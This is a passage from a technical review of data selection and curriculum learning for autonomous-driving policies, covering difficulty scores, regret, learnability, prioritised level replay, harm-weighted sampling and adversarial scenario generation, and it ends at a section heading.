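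The model that learned from these labels consists of two neural networks. The first takes two overhead pictures of each segment, one showing the recording car's path and the other showing the road and everyone else's paths. It converts each picture into a list of numbers and learns to tell whether two pictures belong to the same segment. The second, smaller network then learns to predict the label from those numbers, and its output, between 0 and 1, is the difficulty score.

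The labels came from several planners in different areas, so the score should reflect the segment more than the quirks of any one planner. The training set contained far more failures than real testing produces, so the score isn't a probability. Bronstein and colleagues therefore used the scores mainly to sort the logs into ten equal-sized buckets, from easiest to hardest, and gave each bucket its own sampling weight. Buckets were also practical because the data did not fit in memory and picking out individual segments would have been slow.

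They tried three ways of favouring the harder buckets:

- Hardest only: every sample comes from the hardest bucket.
- Fixed mix: each bucket's weight is the range of scores it covers. The hardest bucket supplies about 57% of the samples and the easiest about 2%.
- Gradual schedule: the buckets start with equal weights, which then shift towards their average scores.

In the gradual schedule, the weight of bucket k after t training steps is

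q_k(t) = (1 − m_k) · 0.999975^t + m_k

where m_k is the bucket's average score, 0.013 for the easiest and 0.573 for the hardest. Dividing by the sum of all ten weights gives the sampling shares. The hardest bucket's share rises from 10% to about 26% after 100,000 steps and 34% after 200,000, while the easiest bucket's share falls from 10% to 4% and then 1%.

### What the policy learned from each selection

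The full training set held more than 5 million ten-second segments, or over 14,000 hours of driving. The policy learned through a mixture of behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the expert's and the policy learns to make its driving harder to distinguish. Bronstein and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random starting points, for 200,000 steps each. They tested it on 20,000 segments drawn from the natural distribution. The table gives the percentage of test drives with each kind of failure.

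| Training data | Collision | Left the road | Left the route | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 3.33 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 3.28 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 5.91 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 3.10 |
| Fixed mix | 1.17 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 3.07 |
| Gradual schedule | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.19 | 2.92 |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28 | 0.65 | 1.18 | 2.94 |

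Ten times as much ordinary data made no measurable difference. However, all the policies trained for the same number of steps, and a longer run might have made better use of the full set's variety. The policy trained on only the easiest tenth crashed almost three times as often as the one trained on everything. Yet it was the best of all the policies at staying on its route, probably because those segments are mostly simple roads with little traffic, where following the route is nearly all there is to learn.

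Favouring the harder segments cut collisions by 14% to 20% compared with training on all segments equally. These reductions are about twice the statistical uncertainty, so they are probably real, but the three versions differ too little to rank with any confidence.

Correcting for the altered odds removed the benefit. In a separate set of runs, the program sampled a bucket more often when the policy's training loss there was high, and it soon drew at least three-quarters of its samples from the hardest bucket. The collision rate was 1.06% without correction, the lowest of any version, but 1.99% with full likelihood ratios, which was worse than not prioritising. Noise is a likely reason, because the correction weights samples very unevenly. When 75% of samples come from the hardest bucket, each of those gets a weight of 0.13, while samples from the other nine buckets get 3.6 on average.

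### The cost of neglecting easy drives

The averages obscure a trade-off between hard and easy segments. The hardest-only and fixed-mix policies had far fewer collisions than the policy trained on a random tenth when tested on the hardest tenth of segments, but they did no better on the easier segments and sometimes did worse, particularly at staying on the road and on the route. Easy segments are so common that a fall of one percentage point in the failure rate on the hardest tenth would be cancelled out by a rise of only 0.11 points on the rest.

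The gradual schedule kept only part of the gain on the hardest segments but remained competitive on the easy ones, so it had the lowest overall failure rate in the table. Two versions that adapted their sampling during training had failure rates of 2.88% and 2.83%, which is within the margin of error.

It's less clear that the gradual change caused the improvement. The schedule also sampled the hardest bucket much less than the fixed mix did, even at the end of training, so the two differ in more than timing. Adding the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth, with no schedule, worked about as well, although that policy had twice as much data. Keeping some easy driving in the set may matter more than the order in which the policy is trained on it.

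When Bronstein and colleagues trained a policy on only the hardest 1% of drives, its overall failure rate was 3.66%, higher than with no selection. Lu and colleagues used the same difficulty model with other learning methods and found a similar pattern. Their combined method adds reinforcement learning to imitation, with a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or too close to the edge of the road. The table gives the percentage of test drives in which the vehicle collided or left the road.

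| Training data | Cloning, hardest 1% of tests | Cloning, all tests | Combined, hardest 1% of tests | Combined, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9.74 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| Hardest tenth | 5.79 | 3.64 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Hardest hundredth | 7.66 | 6.85 | 3.61 | 3.38 |

The hardest tenth was the best training set for both methods. The narrowest selection harmed behaviour cloning most, presumably because cloning has to infer everything about good driving from examples. On the hardest tests, the penalty helped more than the selection did, since the combined method trained on everything failed less often than cloning trained on the best subset. However, the combined method drove more hesitantly. After training on the hardest tenth, it covered about 88% of the recorded driver's distance, compared with 98% for cloning.

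### What the difficulty score leaves out

Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that their labels ignore severity. A near-miss, a scraped wing mirror and a fatal collision with a pedestrian all count as 1. In the formula for expected harm, f × p × H, the logs supply the frequency f and the score roughly estimates the chance of failure p, but nothing represents the harm H.

A developer cannot fix this by multiplying each score by an estimate of H, because a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean twice the risk of a score of 0.4. Bronstein and colleagues did not try to convert the scores into true probabilities, since failures are too rare for the calculation to be stable. Grading the labels by harm before training the model would probably be easier.

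The labels also leave out broken traffic laws, discomfort and lack of progress. A planner that drove past a stopped school bus without coming close to a child would get the label 0. The score probably favours avoidable failures, though, since the recorded driver will usually have come through the same ten seconds unharmed.

A simple rule that discards nearly empty scenes might have worked as well as the model, but Bronstein and colleagues did not test one. Another limitation is that the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the policy did. On a busier set of segments, though, collision rates hardly changed when the team replaced some of these road users with simulated drivers that react.

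### Scoring drives by what they teach

A particular policy may still learn little from a segment that was difficult for several planners. In *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Li, Li and Chen (2026) tried to measure directly how much a recording helps a planner learn. They trained a planner on 5,148 scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives, and set aside 1,286 more for validation.

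They compared three signals. The first combines six features of the scene, including the lowest time to collision and the number of vehicles on conflicting paths. The second is the policy's own training loss, which the program used to introduce easy scenarios before harder ones. The third comes from gradients. Let g_i be the gradient of the policy's error on training scenario i, and g_val the average gradient over the validation scenarios. A small training step of size η on scenario i changes the validation error by about

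−η · (g_i · g_val)

If the product g_i · g_val is positive, practising scenario i also improves the policy on the validation scenarios. For the first and third signals, all scenarios started with equal weight. The weights then spread out until the highest-scoring scenario counted three times as much as the lowest-scoring one. The results are average distances between the planned and recorded paths, over three training runs.

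| Signal | Error in metres |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1.772 ± 0.134 |
| Scene features | 1.822 ± 0.014 |
| Training loss | 2.003 ± 0.391 |
| Gradients | 1.704 ± 0.029 |
| Gradients and scene features | 1.766 ± 0.069 |

Gradients beat scene features in all three runs (p = 0.021), but the improvement over equal weights could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The first result is also fragile, because it is the only one of six comparisons to reach significance. Li and colleagues do not describe a separate test set, so they appear to have measured the error on the same scenarios they used to compute the gradient scores. The test was also open-loop, so the policy's plan never affected what happened next.

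The gradient and feature scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.014. One scenario with many vehicles close by, all moving predictably in parallel lanes, had a low gradient score, while a turn with few other vehicles around had a high one. This fits the earlier point that criticality differs from value for learning, although the experiment was too small to show which is the better guide.

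Training on only the top fifth of scenarios by gradient score more than doubled the error, to 3.687 metres. Li and colleagues attribute this to lost coverage, which is plausible, since a fifth of their data is about 1,000 scenarios, while the hardest tenth of Waymo's is about 500,000. Another possible cause is a minus sign in their printed formula for the score, which contradicts their explanation of it. If the program used that sign too, the "top" fifth contained the least helpful scenarios.

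### How many drives of each kind?

Scoring recordings one at a time ignores overlap between them. A system learns less from the hundredth clip of a difficult merge than from the first, so a developer also needs to know when to stop adding drives of the same kind.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end system, a single model that learns to turn sensor data into a driving path, on up to 4 million recorded examples. Its open-loop error fell in proportion to X^−0.188, where X is the number of examples, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%. In simulation, where the system's actions had consequences, safety improved quickly at first, but the improvement slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

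Targeted additions needed much less data. With the total held constant, Zheng and colleagues raised the number of examples of one rare kind of merge from 643 to 2,569, and the error on it fell from 0.786 to 0.593. On the general trend, the same reduction would take about four and a half times as much data of every kind, which means several million extra examples rather than about 2,000. The comparison is rough because it applies an average trend to a single scenario type, but the difference is very large.

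Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned diminishing returns into a selection method, MOSAIC. It divides the clips into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips within each group using the current policy's driving score on them. Short training runs then show how much the policy improves when it gets n more clips from group i, and the program fits a curve to the results:

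ΔU_i(n) = a_i · (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

Here a_i is the most that the group can contribute, and τ_i sets how quickly the benefit of adding clips runs out. The program repeatedly takes the next clip from whichever group offers the largest gain. Suppose group A has a = 5 and τ = 500, and group B has a = 10 and τ = 4,000. The first clip from A adds about 0.01 points, while the first clip from B adds about 0.0025, so the program starts with A and begins taking clips from B after about 690 clips.

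In one experiment, a policy trained on 1,000 clips had a driving score of 72.0 out of 100, based on nine measures such as avoiding collisions and making progress. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4, while adding 4,000 chosen by MOSAIC raised it to 84.3. MOSAIC needed only about 18% as many clips to match the random selection. Choosing clips for their variety did nearly as well, at 83.6. Choosing the clips the policy was least certain about gave just 73.5, which suggests that a policy's uncertainty is a poor guide to what it should study.

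MOSAIC assumes that each group's contribution is independent of the others. That assumption fails if the system learns much the same thing from two groups. MOSAIC's driving score doesn't grade collisions by how much harm they cause, but the method works with any score, so a developer could use one that does.

Other researchers have asked how much of a data set can be removed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, kept the recordings that added most to the variety of paths the car had driven. Removing 40% of a million samples barely changed the score in simulation (84.5 against 84.2), but removing half lowered it to 79.1. Their measure uses only the recording car's path, so it cannot distinguish driving straight along an empty street from driving straight past a child at the kerb. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes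 a method that selects recordings using the policy's internal representation of the whole scene. It achieved results comparable to those from the full data set with 30% of the annotation budget.

A developer may not have to repeat the selection for every new policy. *TAROT* (2024) chose data using a small network that predicts how other road users will move, and the chosen subset also improved a network with ten times the capacity of the small one.

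### Searching the logs with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, let developers search for scenes by their meaning. Xu and colleagues used one, Google's Gemini, to find rare objects that their other filters did not cover. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) applies the same idea to raw logs, and argues that the versions built to drive a car are too slow and costly to filter large volumes of logs.

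Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, describe in detail such a search, which they ran for a driving competition. They first sorted clips into 240 categories by how the car moved and which kinds of road user were nearby. A construction detour, a school bus unloading and an ambulance ahead could all fall into the same category, so they used a vision-language model to fill in 27 fields for each of 5,258 clips from 32 of its frames. The fields included whether something blocked the view and whether a pedestrian was moving into the car's path.

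Lim and colleagues searched these descriptions for situations similar to their policy's past failures and for rare combinations. They kept every clip of an accident or breakdown and nearly every one with an emergency vehicle, but only a few of the many clips with pedestrians or roadworks. This search and two other methods selected 1,400 clips from a pool of 9,924. Lim and colleagues chose mainly by rarity and resemblance to past failures, but a developer could also use the descriptions to account for the missing factor of severity, for example by giving more weight to clips with people on foot.

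They report no comparison with a random choice of 1,400 clips, so we don't know how much the language model helped. Dimlioglu and colleagues provide better evidence. They had a vision-language model caption a pool of 4,141 clips, grouped the clips by the words in the captions, and used MOSAIC to choose clips from the groups. A policy trained on 2,400 clips chosen this way scored as well as one trained on the whole pool. The captions were used only to form the groups, while the ranking within each group and the estimates of diminishing returns still came from the driving policy's own results.

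## How does a learner in simulation find the scenarios it can learn most from?

A developer who chooses recordings with a method like MOSAIC has to run separate training experiments to find out which clips help. A program that trains a policy in a simulator gets much of this information during training, because it records whether the policy succeeds or fails in every scenario. It can then change which scenarios it selects as the policy improves, which creates a curriculum.

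Most automatic curricula try to find scenarios that the policy has not mastered but could soon learn to handle. If a policy always merges safely into a 50-metre gap, another such merge teaches it almost nothing. If every attempt at an 8-metre gap ends in the same crash, the results don't show which attempts were better. A 15-metre gap that the policy sometimes manages is more useful, because it produces both successes and failures to compare.

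### Regret and learnability

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a scenario and the return the current policy achieves, where return means the total reward for the drive. An impossible scenario has zero regret because no policy could do better, so a search for high regret passes over it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a program searching for the lowest return is rewarded for building impossible scenarios, such as mazes whose exit is walled off. That program follows the maximin rule. Searching for the highest regret corresponds to minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

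The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable return in most driving scenarios, so programs estimate regret from the value estimates V that reinforcement learning often keeps anyway. At each step k, the program compares its prediction with what happened next:

δ_k = r_k + γ · V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

It then adds up these errors from step t to the end of the drive, giving less weight to later ones:

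A_t = Σ (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. A positive A_t means that the drive went better from that point than the program had predicted, and a negative A_t means that it went worse. Three scores for a drive of T steps are in common use:

- Size of value errors: the average of |A_t|
- Positive errors only: the average of max(A_t, 0)
- Best return so far: the average of R_max − V(s_t), where R_max is the highest return the policy has ever achieved in that scenario

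If a four-step drive has A values of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.6, the first score is 0.3 and the second is 0.15. If the policy's best return so far is 1 and the program predicted 0.3 on average, the third score is 0.7.

Each score has a weakness. The first measures surprise, whether or not the policy could have done better. The second depends on the current policy's own predictions, which is partly why Jiang, Dennis and colleagues suggest the third in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). But the third is low for a solvable scenario that the policy has never solved, because R_max is then only the return from its best failed attempt.

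Learnability does not use value estimates. If p is the policy's success rate in a scenario, learnability is p(1 − p). (In the formula for expected harm, p was the chance of failure, but p(1 − p) is the same either way.) *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the formula for tasks that reward only success. There, p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the success rate can still rise. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the policy is.

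The table compares learnability with true regret, assuming that success earns 1 point, failure earns nothing and a perfect driver would always succeed.

| Success rate p | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |

The scenario that the policy almost always fails ranks first by regret, because the policy has so much left to gain on it, but only level with the nearly mastered scenario by learnability. The policy will make little progress on it for now.

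Rutherford and colleagues tested the regret estimates on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. The best-return score did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with success rate, so it tended to favour layouts the robot could already handle. The positive-error score correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also picked out many solved layouts. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return accurately.

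Their own method tries the policy on several thousand random layouts, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and trains on a mixture of these and new random ones. When they tested the single robot on the full range of solvable layouts, all the methods had similar average success rates, but the learnability method did better on each policy's worst layouts. A version that used true regret, restricted to solvable layouts, did about as well, which suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret itself. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of these findings.

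### Prioritised level replay

A score is only useful if the program has a rule for acting on it. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, supplied the rule that most later work builds on. A "level" is their term for a scenario, borrowed from video games. The program repeats these steps:

1. Decide at random whether to draw a new scenario or replay a stored one.
2. Let the policy drive the scenario and learn from the result.
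3. Score the drive, and store the score with the current episode number.
4. Rank all stored scenarios by their latest scores, and use the ranks to update the odds of replaying each one.

The odds in step 4 mix two parts:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

P_score(i) is proportional to rank(i)^(−1/β), so the top-ranked scenario is the most likely to be chosen, and a higher β makes the probabilities more even. P_stale(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the policy last drove scenario i. The staleness term is needed because the policy keeps changing. A scenario that was far too hard 10,000 episodes ago may now be at the right difficulty, but the program can only determine this by running it again.

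Suppose the store holds three scenarios, ranked first, second and third by score, which the policy last drove one, three and six episodes ago. With β = 1, the score part gives them probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. The staleness part gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. With ρ = 0.3, the combined probabilities are 41%, 28% and 31%, so the third scenario is more likely to be chosen than the second because its score is older.

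Jiang and colleagues scored scenarios by the size of the errors in the learner's value estimates. Compared with uniform sampling, their method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games. Using ranks instead of raw scores also helped, probably because a single inflated score then has less effect.

In their 2021 paper, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues changed step 2 so that the policy learns only from replayed scenarios, and new ones are only scored. This discards training data, but they proved that if the process reaches an equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

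Prioritised level replay can only choose among scenarios that some other process supplies. Two related methods make their own:

- PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, trains a program to design scenarios in which a second driver does well and the learner does badly. The difference between their returns is the estimate of regret, so an impossible scenario earns the designer nothing.
- ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random changes to high-regret scenarios, such as adding an obstacle, and keeps the altered versions only if their estimated regret is also high.

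PAIRED trains three networks against one another, which can be unstable. On simulated racetracks, its designer often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second driver. ACCEL avoids this by not training a designer, but it assumes that small changes to a scenario cause only small changes in regret. That assumption may fail in driving, where moving a parked van by one metre can hide a child completely.

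### Seven scores on up to 80,000 traffic scenes

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) describes CL4AD, the largest test of these ideas in driving. CL4AD is built on GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of traffic scenes at once and normally picks them at random, as the similar simulator GIGAFLOW does. The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and one policy controls up to 64 vehicles in it. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching the place where its recording ended and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The scene continues after a collision, so a vehicle can crash and still reach its goal.

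Koprulu and colleagues combined prioritised level replay with seven scores:

- The three regret estimates described above.
- Learnability, where p is the share of vehicles in the scene that reach their goals, and a stricter version that counts only vehicles that arrive without colliding or leaving the road.
- Two measures of realism, which score a scene by how far the vehicles' positions or actions differ from those in the recording.

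They compared these with uniform sampling and with four fixed rules, which favoured scenes with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast vehicles or vehicles far apart. Each run lasted two billion steps and took about 60 hours on one high-end graphics processor. They then tested the policies in scenes not used for training.

| Training scenes | Scores behind the result | Advantage over uniform sampling |
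|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly all | 99% success about a billion steps earlier, in 77% less time |
| 10,000 | Best return so far; difference in actions | 99% success with over 55% fewer steps |
| 80,000 | Learnability | 72% better sample efficiency |

If training time is proportional to the number of steps, the figures for 1,000 scenes imply that uniform sampling took roughly 1.3 billion steps and the curricula about 0.3 billion. Scoring and ranking the scenes added only about 1% to the running time. On a smaller graphics processor, with 100 scenes at a time instead of 800, the curriculum still reached 99% success 67% sooner than uniform sampling. The size of value errors was the only score that barely beat uniform sampling on the smallest set. It counts unexpected penalties as well as unexpected successes, so it tends to pick scenes with many crashes.

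Uniform sampling also reached 99% eventually, so the curricula mainly saved time. That matters a lot to a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that a curriculum produces a safer driver when there is time to train fully.

The 99% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The public test recordings contain only about one second of driving, so the goals are about one second away and there is little time for anything to go wrong. A vehicle that collides on the way to its goal still counts as a success. Collisions did fall to near zero with the best-return score, but such short drives provide little evidence about safety. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the success rates themselves, because all the methods were given the same test.

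### When counting vehicles works as well

On the largest set, a fixed rule that favoured scenes with many vehicles did as well as prioritised level replay, one of the best curricula. The other three fixed rules did no better than uniform sampling. On the smallest set, however, the curricula reached the same success rate 66% faster than the many-vehicles rule and 40% faster than the rule that favoured scenes with few vehicles.

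Koprulu and colleagues suggest that crowded scenes stay useful because one policy drives all the vehicles. When the policy improves, every vehicle's behaviour changes and creates new conflicts for the others, and more vehicles mean more of these conflicts. Another possible reason is that scores become less reliable on a large set, whereas the number of vehicles in a recording is fixed. In a run of two billion steps, the program fills 800 simulated worlds about 1,000 times, so it selects each of 80,000 scenes only about ten times on average, and many of its scores will be old.

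A developer with 80,000 scenes and little time could reasonably start by counting the vehicles in each. But this result comes from only two training runs, and nobody could have predicted from the smaller sets that the rule would work. Without such evidence, an adaptive score is the safer choice.

The scores themselves also favoured different amounts of traffic. On the smallest set, the regret estimates drifted towards crowded scenes and learnability towards emptier ones. This is partly because Koprulu and colleagues measure p as the share of controlled vehicles that reach their goals in a single drive. If one of two vehicles fails, p is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25. If one of 50 fails, p is 0.98 and learnability is 0.0196, even if the same vehicle crashes every time. A scene with a single controlled vehicle would always score zero, because p could only be 0 or 1. Measuring p for each vehicle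 over repeated drives would remove this distortion but require more simulation.

The successful curricula also gave high-scoring scenes surprisingly little extra weight. With 1,000 stored scenes and β = 0.1, at the low end of the usual range, the top-ranked scene would get 99.9% of the score-based draws. Koprulu and colleagues found that higher values worked better and used 2 or 4. At β = 4, the top scene gets 0.4% of those draws, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling, and the lowest-ranked scene keeps three-quarters of its uniform share. When they kept only the top 100 scenes in the store, the policy reached high success early but collided and left the road more often during about the first 600 updates. Waymo's experiments with recorded drives showed a similar risk in selecting too narrowly.

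### Realistic practice and realistic driving

Koprulu and colleagues designed the two realism scores to focus practice on scenes where the policy drove least like the recorded humans. Both scores sped up training, probably because a new policy that drives very differently from the recording is usually also failing.

Practising scenes chosen by position or by action made the driving less like human driving. On a standard measure of realism, the resulting policies scored 0.652 and 0.631, compared with 0.689 for the policy from uniform sampling and 0.832 for the recordings themselves. Their paths were slightly closer to the recorded ones, with average errors of 9.6 and 9.4 metres compared with 10.3 for uniform sampling. As in the school-bus example, practice could not make up for a gap in the reward, which gives no credit for braking smoothly or keeping to the speed limit.

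One part of the realism test may also bear on safety, because it compares how the policies and the human drivers behave at the edge of the road. Uniform sampling scored 0.901, while the seven curricula scored between 0.685 and 0.804, with learnability lowest. Koprulu and colleagues attribute the gap to uniform sampling staying closer to the recorded data. But human drivers seldom leave the road, so the lower scores may mean the policies trained with curricula did so more often. The main test would probably have missed this because its goals were so close.

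### Junctions without traffic lights

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a method based on ACCEL in CARLA, a simulator that renders camera images. The policy had to cross junctions without traffic lights. The method represented each junction as a network of points along the road, where it could place vehicles or obstacles, and it could also choose a vehicle's destination or change its speed. In 80% of rounds, it trained the policy on stored scenarios and then made two random changes to each one. In the rest, it generated new scenarios. It scored every scenario by positive value errors and stored only those that scored higher than the lowest-scoring scenario already stored.

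They compared this curriculum with training on a fixed set of scenarios and on randomly generated ones, then tested the policies at junctions that were not used in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Traffic density | Success: fixed set | Success: random | Success: curriculum | Collisions: random | Collisions: curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
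| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% | 45% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% | 65% | 44% |

The curriculum's advantage over random scenarios grew from 9 percentage points in light traffic to 21 in the heaviest. The policy trained with the curriculum also learned faster. After one million updates, it succeeded in 50% of the heaviest-traffic tests, while the policy trained on random scenarios succeeded in only 35% after two million. The curriculum-trained policy also drove slightly faster, so it did not avoid collisions simply by driving slowly.

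These gains are larger than the final differences in GPUDrive, probably because none of the policies was close to mastering the task. With more time, training on random scenarios might have caught up. The individual figures are also noisy. At the middle density, for example, the success rate with random training went from 25% to 14% to 39% at successive checkpoints. Abouelazm and colleagues also compare the methods by number of policy updates, which probably leaves out the extra drives the curriculum needs to score new and altered scenarios.

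### Measuring what a mixture of scenarios teaches

Regret, learnability and difficulty only estimate how much a policy gains from practice. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gain directly. They trained ten copies of a policy, each on a different mixture of scenarios, and tested them all. They carried the best copies, already trained, into the next round, and combined and altered those copies' mixtures to make new ones. After 12 rounds, they averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed schedule of six stages.

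The schedule began with dense traffic, moved to smooth, well-spaced traffic, then to fast, crowded scenes, and then to quiet roads with complicated edges. The last two stages were slow or calm, with long gaps between vehicles, so the schedule didn't simply progress from easy to hard. Ye and colleagues interpret the final stage as consolidating what the policy had already learned.

They then trained new policies from scratch with this schedule and with three alternatives, five times each. All the methods started from the same 400 Waymo recordings.

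| Training | Overall score | Collisions, Waymo tests | Collisions, nuScenes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenarios | 78.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard curriculum | 79.8 | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial scenarios | 80.1 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| Six-stage schedule | 82.7 | 13.2% | 21.9% |

The schedule had the best overall score, but on nuScenes, a second collection of recorded traffic, it hardly reduced collisions compared with replaying the recordings. Most of its advantage there came from the learner leaving the road less often.

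Finding the schedule took three million steps, compared with 300,000 for a run with the finished schedule. The alternatives were not given a comparable search. Ye and colleagues also did not compare their schedule with prioritised level replay, so it is unclear whether the search finds anything that an adaptive score that takes little compute would miss. The main advantage of the search is that a developer can choose the final test. If that test graded collisions by severity, the search would favour mixtures that prevented severe ones.

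### Learnable and harmless

None of the usual scores accounts for harm. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of its attempts at a tight parking space and 98% of its encounters with a child stepping out. Parking has a learnability of 0.25 and the child encounter 0.0196, so parking scores about 13 times as high. But with the invented harm figures used earlier, a failed parking attempt causes 0.0002 deaths and a failure with the child causes 0.3. Averaged over successes and failures, that is 0.0001 deaths per parking attempt and 0.006 per encounter with the child, or 60 times as many.

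The driving experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. GPUDrive left out everyone outside a vehicle, and Abouelazm and colleagues leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work. Their policies also drove at only 2 to 3 metres per second. In GPUDrive, every collision carried the same 0.75-point penalty, regardless of how severe it would have been.

An obvious remedy is to multiply learnability by severity. Rutherford, Koprulu, Abouelazm, Ye and their colleagues do not do this. Some related methods do give weight to bad outcomes:

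- *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that aims to improve its worst results, measured by conditional value at risk, and practises more under high-risk conditions, such as dangerous hours of the day.
- *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) orders generated scenarios so as to strengthen a statistical guarantee of safety.
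- The method in *From Attacks to Curricula* predicts the policy's success before simulating a scenario and favours those with low predicted success, however severe a failure would be.

Multiplying by severity would help, but the result wouldn't equal avoidable harm. The table applies this multiplication to the four invented scenarios, with frequency included. The last two columns are per billion miles.

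| Scenario (invented figures) | Learnability | Frequency × learnability × harm | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary braking ahead | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Parking scrape | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.08 |
| Child stepping out | 0.0196 | 2.94 | 2.25 |
| Wrong-way driver | 0.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The scenario with the wrong-way driver has the highest learnability score, but the one with the child has the most avoidable harm. The learnability score counts crashes with wrong-way drivers as room for improvement, even though most of them are unavoidable.

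Much of this error disappears if the program scores each concrete scenario separately. If the wrong-way car follows the same path every time, a crash is either avoidable or unavoidable in each version of the encounter. The policy never succeeds in the unavoidable versions, so their learnability is zero, and it practises the few in which it could learn to avoid a crash. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to predictable tasks like these, where the only outcomes are success and failure.

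True regret would not need this correction. If the only reward is a penalty equal to the harm a failure causes, regret is (p_now − p_best) × H, where p_now and p_best are again chances of failure. Multiplying this by frequency gives exactly the formula for avoidable harm. This does not hold for the usual estimates of regret. One estimate treats the best return so far as something the policy could always achieve, so when the wrong-way driver behaves unpredictably, a single lucky escape can make regret look too high. The positive-error score ignores moments that went worse than predicted, including unexpected crashes.

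A developer could also add severity by using it as one of the two rankings in a technique that Koprulu and colleagues tested for other purposes. They ranked scenes separately by two scores and sampled them according to their average rank. Early in training, combining the best-return score with the stricter version of learnability worked at least as well as using either one alone. However, averaging ranks can keep scenes in practice that multiplying scores would rule out. Among 1,000 scenes, an unavoidable crash ranked first for severity and last for learnability would land in the middle and still get a fair amount of practice, whereas the product of its scores would be zero.

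Either method could still overlook a severe scenario in which the policy rarely fails. If the policy fails in 2% of encounters with the child, there is an 82% chance that it will not fail in ten drives. The program would then estimate p as 1 and learnability as zero, and multiplying by severity would still give zero. The program needs 149 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It could save simulator time by requiring that many only for scenarios in which a failure could kill someone, and accepting ten for less serious ones, such as parking.

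## Should scenarios be invented to make the driver fail?

When a policy rarely fails, finding its failures by chance takes many drives. A developer can find them sooner with a second program that alters the traffic to cause them, for instance by making a parked car pull out just as the self-driving car reaches it. Researchers call these adversarial scenarios, and they call training the policy on them adversarial training.

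### A game between the traffic and the driver

Adversarial training has two players. A generator with parameters ψ turns an ordinary scene φ into an altered scene φ′, and a policy with parameters θ drives in it. If J(π_θ, φ′) is the policy's expected return, the game is

max_θ min_ψ E[J(π_θ, φ′)]

The generator adjusts ψ to lower the return and the policy adjusts θ to raise it, usually in turns. Once the policy can handle one kind of attack, the generator has to find another, so the scenarios get harder without anyone writing new ones.

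Two earlier methods shaped the work on driving: KING (Hanselmann and colleagues, 2022) and CAT (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023). KING uses gradients from a model of how vehicles move to adjust the paths of nearby vehicles until one of them hits the car. CAT predicts several paths another vehicle might take and chooses one by multiplying three probabilities: that the vehicle would take this path, that the car would respond in a certain way, and that they would then collide. CAT has become a standard baseline for newer methods.

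Nothing in the formula itself limits the generator to events that could happen or to crashes that a driver could avoid.

### Searching for the most likely failure

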